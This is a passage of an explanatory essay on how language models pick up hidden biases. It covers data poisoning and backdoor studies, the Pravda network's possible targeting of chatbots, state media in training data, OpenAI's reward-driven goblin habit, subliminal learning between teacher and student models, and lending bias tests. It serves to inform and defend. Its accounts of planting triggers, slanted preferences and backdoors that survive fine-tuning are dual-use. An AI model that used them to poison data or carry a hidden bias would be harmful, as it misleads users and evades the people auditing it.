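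The planted behaviours are also very different from hidden bias. Somebody will notice a payment agent that suddenly produces gibberish, but a loan agent that undervalues one kind of applicant is harder to spot because it keeps working. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, giving harmful actions by agents in particular contexts as an example. Other researchers have since tested that case by tampering with records of agents' work.

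### Preferences that need no trigger

A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had planted something closer to a slanted judgement. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on example conversations and then training them on which answers people prefer.

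Three of their four attacks used a trigger, while the fourth planted beliefs that anyone asking about the subject could encounter. The researchers wrote false or one-sided answers for 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as the areas of Texas and California. They prepared 50 questions on each comparison, put 40 into the training data and kept 10 for testing. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite.

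Even after both steps of later training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers about products and facts more than clean models did. One told a user that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The gibberish backdoor also survived, as did one that made a model repeat its private instructions. Only a backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable effect after the later training.

Someone who wanted an agent to recommend a certain supplier or fund could use a planted preference of this kind. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for the gibberish attack, which still worked with a hundredth as much. They also used the same amount of training text for every size of model, so their study cannot show whether success depended on the share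 of poisoned text or its total amount.

Graf and colleagues come closer to an answer. They planted preferences for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data, and larger models received more data in proportion to their size. The researchers then recorded how often each model favoured the promoted company in comparisons it had not seen. A model trained without the planted text did so a little more than half the time.

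Graf and colleagues report their results by share, but their figures also allow a comparison by amount:

| Model size (weights) | Share of planted text | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift before fine-tuning (percentage points) | Shift after fine-tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
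| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

With about 270,000 planted tokens, both models shift by around ten points before fine-tuning, even though the planted text makes up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's data. With ten times as many planted tokens, both shift by around 18 points. This suggests that a standing bias, like a backdoor, depends more on the amount of planted text than on its share. Graf and colleagues do not make this claim, and all of their models are tiny by commercial standards. The 270,000 tokens were also spread across several thousand short passages rather than 250 long documents.

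The bias made the models favour the planted company more often, but not every time. With the smallest dose, the model with 709 million weights favoured it in 63% of comparisons, up from 52%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, it reduced a shift of 19 points to less than three, and left no measurable shift when the planted text looked like plain prose instead of a conversation. But Zhang and colleagues still found a bias in models of up to 7 billion weights, so these results don't show that size alone protects a model.

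Researchers have also measured how the effect of implanting false facts grows with the number of documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights accepted 8% of the false facts after one document about each, 28% after 100 and only 32% after 500. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to treat a false fact as true after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the effect kept growing after that. These numbers differ so much that a single threshold for all beliefs is unlikely. The number of documents needed may depend on the model, the test and how plausible the claim is. For absurd claims, *Believe It or Not* found that repeating a small set of documents worked less well than using many different ones.

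*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that contradicted facts they had already learned. Even when at least 90% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer only 55% to 64% of the time. Their answers also tended to change abruptly rather than gradually. A firm that tests an updated model only occasionally might not notice such a change until after it has happened.

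These three experiments varied the number or share of false documents but not the amount of clean text around them, so they cannot confirm that a fixed number of false documents is enough to create a standing bias however much clean text surrounds them. The closest support in fine-tuning is an earlier result that Souly and colleagues cite, in which about 100 poisoned examples made a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, the model's judgement of that company would be slanted.

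### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has no connection with the older Russian publication of that name. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites, and its operators collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing original articles. The network has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, mostly with machine translations, according to *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

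In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued that the network might be writing for AI systems rather than people, which its researchers called "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call making chatbots repeat propaganda the network's "potential intent". That caution is reasonable, because the mass translation and millions of articles could also be an attempt to fill search results or to impress whoever pays for the work.

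The next month, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the network famous. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its false stories 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different set of sites, which pose as local American newspapers. NewsGuard had tested chatbots on stories from those sites a year earlier, in Sadeghi (2024), *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, and found that they repeated those stories about one third of the time too.

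For the Pravda audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers and gave no real response in 18.22%. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so nobody can check whether those with web search did worse than those without.

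NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but others turned this into a claim about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) uses "training data" in its headline but NewsGuard's phrase "retrieved data" in the article. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots. The audit could not have shown that, because it recorded only the chatbots' answers.

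Wikipedia is a possible route for Pravda content into both training and retrieval, because developers almost always include it in pretraining data and search engines rank it highly. DFRLab and the research company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for articles that linked to Pravda sites and found that contributors had steadily used them as sources. A claim repeated on Wikipedia can look more respectable than it did on the original site. But counting links cannot show whether any model learned the claims.

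### Little-covered topics and chatbots' answers

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a different explanation, data voids. These are topics on which reliable sources have written little, so searches mostly find unreliable ones. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and coded all 416 answers by hand.

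Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the others warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation. The remaining third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which could still mislead a reader who did not recognise the name.

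The researchers asked five questions from NewsGuard's audit, three about well-known false claims that the press had already debunked, and five about obscure details found only in Pravda's stories. Fourteen of the citations came from NewsGuard's questions, the other 20 from the obscure ones, and none from those about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all three kinds of question, so they prefer the explanation that the chatbots found little else to cite.

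The gap between 33% and 5% comes partly from differences in method. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, not publishing the full list, and including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their sample is small, and they call it preliminary. Neither rate measures how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because both teams asked about known false stories.

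The study is good evidence about citations but weaker evidence about training. All four chatbots could search the web, and nobody repeated the questions with search off. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not use a Pravda site as support. Gemini produced 14 of the 21, although nearly all the citations came from Copilot. Gemini's 14 answers may have come from other websites, something in its weights, or a guess.

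Planted text should also affect a model's weights most on obscure topics, because a model learns the proportions in its data. A few hundred copies of a false story should change little when thousands of reliable articles contradict it, but much more when they are almost the only text on the subject. Errors concentrated on obscure questions would therefore be consistent with either retrieval or training as the cause. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could deliberately target such gaps in coverage, but they think Pravda's indiscriminate translation makes this unlikely.

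*SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results on 20 Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, shows how easily a search can return this kind of material. Each query was worded once neutrally and once in the propaganda's own terms. About 15% of the documents in the final set came from sites on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. An agent searching for news about a sanctioned company or a damaged pipeline could retrieve such pages regardless of what it learned in training.

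### State media in training data

Researchers have tested the training route more directly, using state media in general. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, an open collection of web text for pretraining. Its makers had already removed duplicates and low-quality pages, so the usual filters do not keep such articles out. State media often publish in correct, formal prose, which quality filters are meant to keep.

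The most thorough study, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compared news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open training dataset. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

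They then tested commercial models for signs of having trained on the same text. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. A model that can finish a distinctive phrase has probably seen it in training, so these results are evidence about the models' weights.

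To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an openly available model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and described a "people's democracy". Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted articles added to it.

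Commercial models show a matching pattern. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare answers blind, and they judged the answers in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than those in English 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This result is only a correlation, and the researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a strong case that state media have influenced commercial models through training.

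The Chinese articles are skewed data rather than poisoning, because the state wrote them for human readers, possibly without anyone having AI models in mind. A developer who looks only for attacks would therefore have no reason to remove them.

Some developers have started to filter training data by source. The makers of TildeOpen, an open model meant to represent languages more equally, removed the domains of the Pravda network along with others under EU sanctions. In *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) they write that, as far as they know, nobody had filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way before. A blocklist takes little effort to apply and is easy to check, but it misses copies on other sites. Only 12% of the matching documents in the Chinese study came from a known government or news domain. If Russian propaganda spreads in a similar way, a blocklist would miss most of it.

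Researchers could use the same methods on Pravda. They could look for its articles in open training datasets, ask models without web search to complete phrases typical of its sites, and compare small models trained with and without its text. But even a clear result would be hard to attribute to the network. Its operators mostly copy and translate what Russian state media have published, so a model that had memorised a story might have learned it from the original.

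## Traits passed on through model-written data: OpenAI's "goblin" habit and subliminal learning

The best-documented case so far of an unplanned skew in a widely used model comes from OpenAI. From late 2025, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The company traced the habit using its training records, which outsiders don't have. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward in training caused the habit, which then entered training data that the models had written.

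### How OpenAI traced the habit

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

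A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. If the models had picked up a trend from the web, the word should have been spread more evenly.

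The Nerdy instructions explained part of the pattern, since they asked for playfulness. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The tasks had to match because some, such as writing a fantasy story, would produce goblins under any reward. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

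This still did not explain the goblins in other settings, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the rate without the instructions started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

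Last, it searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most of the frogs were there for good reason. OpenAI describes the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word.
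3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model produce the word even more readily.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The paired comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, and the search shows that such words were in the fine-tuning data. But OpenAI does not say how much of the growth came from reused answers rather than directly from the reward. It also does not report training a model without the reward to see whether the habit still appeared, which would have been the most direct test. Nobody outside the company can check the figures, which are all relative and so do not show how common goblin mentions were overall.

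### An instruction that hid the symptom

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), forbids talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It made the model mention creatures less often but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for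 users who wanted the creature references back.

An instruction in one product also does not affect other software built on the same model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reports that users first noticed the pattern when they ran the model in OpenClaw, a tool whose agents control a computer to complete tasks. One user wrote that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. Codex's instruction probably did not apply to those agents.

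### The same fault in a loan agent

Suppose a bank trains its loan agent with a reward for explanations that sound prudent. Businesses with seasonal income give the agent more risks to mention, so refusing them scores slightly higher than approving them, and the agent starts to refuse them more often. The bank then fine-tunes the next version on the highest-scoring decisions, and that version refuses them even more often. All five steps of the loop have occurred without an odd word such as "goblin" appearing in the output.

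| Step in OpenAI's investigation | Why it worked for goblins | How it would go for seasonal businesses |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | People who used ChatGPT often saw the same odd habit again and again | Each applicant sees one refusal, with a plausible reason |
| Word counts | "Goblin" is rare in ordinary answers | "Seasonal income" and "thin reserves" belong in any honest credit file |
| Clustering by setting | OpenAI could count mentions for each personality | The bank would have to record the type of business and think of comparing refusals by it |
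| Comparison of paired outputs | Analysts could sort outputs by whether they contained the word | Analysts could compare the scores for approving and refusing the same application, once they suspected the reward |
| Search of the fine-tuning data | A text search finds the word | A search finds many refusals, each of which may look correct |

The paired comparison carries over best because it does not depend on an unusual word. But somebody must first suspect a particular kind of decision, and OpenAI became suspicious only after a colleague noticed two funny words. Even then, finding the cause took months from the first count. A bank would also struggle to write an instruction like the one in Codex, because it would have to know which borrowers the agent was treating unfairly.

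### Learning a preference from numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text never mentions the trait. Searching the data therefore doesn't reveal the trait, whereas the goblins were visible in the data. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and several other teams have since repeated and extended the experiment.

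The effect matters because developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation, to pass on useful abilities. Researchers call the model that produces the data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
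2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student began as a copy of the same model, and its training did not include the teacher's system prompt.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

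The main model was Qwen2.5 7B, one of the four in the brain-rot study. Before training, it named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named the wolf in 50.4%, the best result among the training settings that used the model's default system prompt. That may be an underestimate, because the count excluded "wolverine", which many of the wolf students answered instead. The effect did not appear for some animals, including dolphins.

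According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the filter in the original study removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and the trait still passed through what was left, so careless filtering does not explain the result. Training on numbers does not produce such preferences by itself either. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how far students' internal representations of images moved towards the teacher's trait after training on numbers. The average shift was 5.44% when the teacher had a trait and about zero when it had none, which shows that the trait had spread from numbers to images.

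### Why the starting model matters

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same model. A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both set to zero. Its output on number tasks is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. The teacher is a copy with *b* raised to 1, so its output on number tasks is also 1. The student is another copy, trained only to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, although its training data had nothing to do with owls.

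Suppose the student is a different model, whose output on number tasks is *a* − *b*. The same training ends with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at −0.5, so its preference for owls falls.

Cloud and colleagues gave a general argument for models that start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. In outline, the shared starting weights are *θ* and the teacher's weights are *θ* + *Δ*, where *Δ* is a small change. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by roughly *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training penalises the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by *η JᵀJΔ*, where *η* is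 the learning rate. The dot product of this step and *Δ* is *η*‖*JΔ*‖², which cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input.

This argument does not fully cover the wolf experiment, in which the teacher and student started with identical weights and differed only in their instructions. The student also received only the numbers the teacher produced, not the probabilities behind them. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that one would expect a trait to pass through the full probabilities, but that its transfer through sampled numbers is harder to explain.

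In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the model's internal activity. They found that telling a model to love an animal has much the same effect as shifting its internal activity in one fixed direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The trait passed on again when they removed the instruction and applied the shift directly.

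Their account also helps explain why some animal preferences don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried in Qwen, including rabbits and frogs, the push never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences either. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, so one model's numbers are of little use for teaching another. But a single direction may not be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that training only one such direction on numbers from an instructed teacher did not reliably transfer the trait.

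A shared starting point is very helpful for subliminal learning but not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models of 160 million weights, some of which differed only in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They counted a student as having learned the preference if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

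| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those trials (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The largest rise between models that differed in both starting weights and data order was 61.1 points, so a particular pair can show a large effect even when the median is low. Many of the strongest results needed long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language, which a firm would probably notice. But transfer was easier when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. In that setting, a liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and some of those models had far more than 160 million weights.

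### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of one fine-tuning technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small addition to them, so that a table of weights becomes

*W* = *W₀* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *W₀* is the original table, *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that training fills in, and *α* is a scaling factor the user chooses. The rank *r* is the width of the narrow tables. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

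In their experiments, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. The student named the wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. They suggest that at certain ranks the student reproduces the teacher's numbers through the preference linked to them, rather than by learning the number patterns alone. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

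*Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026), a LessWrong post, replied directly to Nief and colleagues. They had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, students at low ranks learned the preference too. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 10,000 examples, they showed no effect at any learning rate. With 250,000, the preference appeared at every LoRA rank, and as the data grew towards a million examples, full fine-tuning came close to the same level. Training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than repeating the same 10,000 up to 40 times.

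Feng calls the work preliminary, but Tang and colleagues separately found transfer under full fine-tuning in a different model, so the claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artefact looks too strong. LoRA does make the effect easier to produce with little data, and small datasets are common in practice. Nief and colleagues point out that many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. A bank that adapts a rented model to a few thousand model-written records may well be using it.

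Nief and colleagues also call the effect fragile because it depends on the system prompt. In one experiment, they trained students with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". When tested with the same prompt, the best students named the wolf in 97.9% of answers, compared with 0.9% when the prompt said "You are Qwen" instead. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes the trait easy to miss. If a bank tests its model under one system prompt and runs it under another, the test could miss a preference that the agent has in use. The system prompt would then work like a backdoor trigger that nobody had planned.

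Feng found that a test can also miss a trait while it is developing. In one run with full fine-tuning, the probability the student gave to "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never named the cat during the first thousand training steps and then seemed to develop the preference suddenly. Common settings for generating text drop the least likely words, so the growing preference did not show in the early answers. A tester who can read the probabilities is more likely to catch such a change early than one who only collects answers.

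### What reading the data cannot reveal

Developers usually check what a dataset will teach by reading a sample or asking a language model to judge it a few examples at a time. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, explains why this can fail. Each example may be only very weakly connected with a trait, but training adds up the connections across the whole dataset.

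Suppose that an average list of numbers is 1% more likely to come from a teacher model told to love owls than from the same model without that instruction. A single list is then almost no evidence of which one wrote it, but 10,000 lists together are 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely to come from the teacher told to love owls. An output guardrail that checks one loan decision at a time has the same difficulty as a judge who reads one list at a time, because each output alone contains so little evidence.

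Syla and Li think the data mostly strengthens tendencies the student already had, rather than giving it new information. If they are right, a list of numbers could strengthen a prejudice the model had already picked up from the web, but could not teach it the details of a fraud it knew nothing about. They also stress that the data is not a secret code, since neither model encrypts or decrypts anything.

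Statistics on the whole dataset can sometimes reveal part of the signal. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. Earlier studies of larger assistant models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the order must also matter in those models. An inspector could compare the number frequencies in a suspect dataset with those from a clean version of the same teacher, but would need to have that clean version and would still miss any signal in the order.

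Developers need to know how a teacher was trained as well as its test results, because two teachers with the same result can affect their students differently. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers learned from written documents to favour bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the preference.

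This makes provenance more important for data written by models. The record should name the model that wrote each batch, the instructions it had and the data behind it. A developer can then choose a teacher from a different model family, which usually weakens the transfer, or train a control student on data from an unbiased teacher and compare the two students. The record also helps the developer decide what to do with data written by a faulty model after withdrawing it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tested chains in which each student became the teacher of the next, and found that traits that reached the first student mostly faded slowly or held steady. OpenAI's goblin habit grew instead, which fits the company's explanation that a reward kept favouring it.

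If a bank trains a new loan agent on records written by a biased one, the new agent could learn the bias even if the records mention neither the district it disadvantages nor any refused loan. Nobody has shown this for lending. Most of the experiments gave test models a preference for an animal, a tree or a colour, and researchers do not yet know how well the results predict the transfer of a complicated judgement about credit.

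The goblin filter could work because the unwanted trait was a set of words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that cleaning a dataset did not remove every trait they had planted. They recommend also using white-box methods and auditing the trained model.

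## Loans and investments: bias that no single decision reveals

A bank's agent can become biased without an attacker or a biased teacher model. Ordinary web text contains old prejudices about borrowers and covers famous companies far more than obscure ones, and a model trained on it may reflect both in its decisions. Researchers have tested for such bias by giving language models loan applications that differ in one detail and investment cases with equally strong arguments on both sides.

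### Mortgage applications that differ only in race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran the best-known loan experiment, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (April 2024). They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) and leaving everything else, including income, debt and loan size, unchanged. They gave each version separately to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and asked whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

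The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application identified the borrower as Black. It also recommended interest rates that averaged 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would reduce the chance of approval by the same amount. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. For a Black borrower with a score of 654 and a loan of average size, the higher rate would add about $35,000 in interest over 30 years.

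Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants, and five approved significantly fewer Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, but to nearly all of those about white applicants. A bank that left cases without a usable answer out of its statistics would miss this difference.

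Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried applications that indicated race only through the applicant's name or city. In another version, they stated the race but added an instruction to the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | about 0 | 14 |
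| Race, with an instruction to obey fair lending laws | about 2.5 | about 25 |
| A typically Black or white name | 1.3 | 10 |
| The city in the state with the most or fewest Black residents | 0.3 (could be chance) | 6 |

The instruction to use no bias worked surprisingly well for so little effort, but Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubt that such instructions solve the problem. They tested five openly available models from mid-2024 and concluded that the bias lies deep in the models' internal activity, where a prompt may only mask it. They instead shifted that activity away from the influence of race, which reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by 70% at best. Bowen and colleagues got a reduction at least as large from a one-sentence instruction, although they tested different models.

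Cook and Kazinnik also found that the direction of a bias can depend on the question the model is asked. Among applicants with low credit scores, Mistral 7B recommended higher interest rates for Black men than for white men, but was more confident about approving loans for Black men. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have concluded that the model favoured Black borrowers.

### Results on newer models

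The penalty for Black applicants does not appear consistently in newer models. The longest record comes from hiring, where *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models for racial bias with 24,024 paired job postings each. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) strongly favoured white applicants, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) favoured neither.

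Some loan tests found bias in the opposite direction. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B favoured minority applicants, and five models favoured women. The models' written reasoning did not mention minority status or gender, so even a loan officer who read it carefully would not have discovered the bias.

Other tests found almost no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.27% of one group and 27.13% of the other. The names still affected its internal activity, and the effect grew stronger through most of the network.

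In the broadest test of recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 12 basic applications in each field with 40 names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. At the usual 5% significance level, 36 comparisons would produce about two false alarms by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 then showed a significant difference between groups.

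Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge limits to that result. When they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings, their method reliably recovered the large ones but not the smallest. In lending, they could not rule out a ranking penalty smaller than about 0.13 positions among four candidates. They also signalled race only through names, and in the 2024 experiment names produced a much smaller gap than stating the race. Their results are therefore reassuring about large biases in these five models, but a bank would still have to test its own model with its own prompts.

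### Preferences among shares

Investment bias can be harder to define because two competent analysts may disagree about the same share. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to get around this by balancing the evidence. For each of 427 large US companies, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent equally strong reasons to buy and to sell, each worth a 5% change in price. They then asked six other models to choose, ten times per company, with the reasons in random order. They scored each model's preference as

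|times it chose to buy − times it chose to sell| / 10

A score of 1 means that the model made the same choice every time.

| Model | Sector with the highest score | Sector with the lowest score | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Energy, 0.96 | Everyday consumer goods, 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Technology, 0.84 | Basic materials, 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
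| Qwen3 235B | Utilities, 0.65 | Non-essential consumer goods, 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Energy, 0.54 | Basic materials, 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | Energy, 0.48 | Communication services, 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | Basic materials, 0.47 | Communication services, 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

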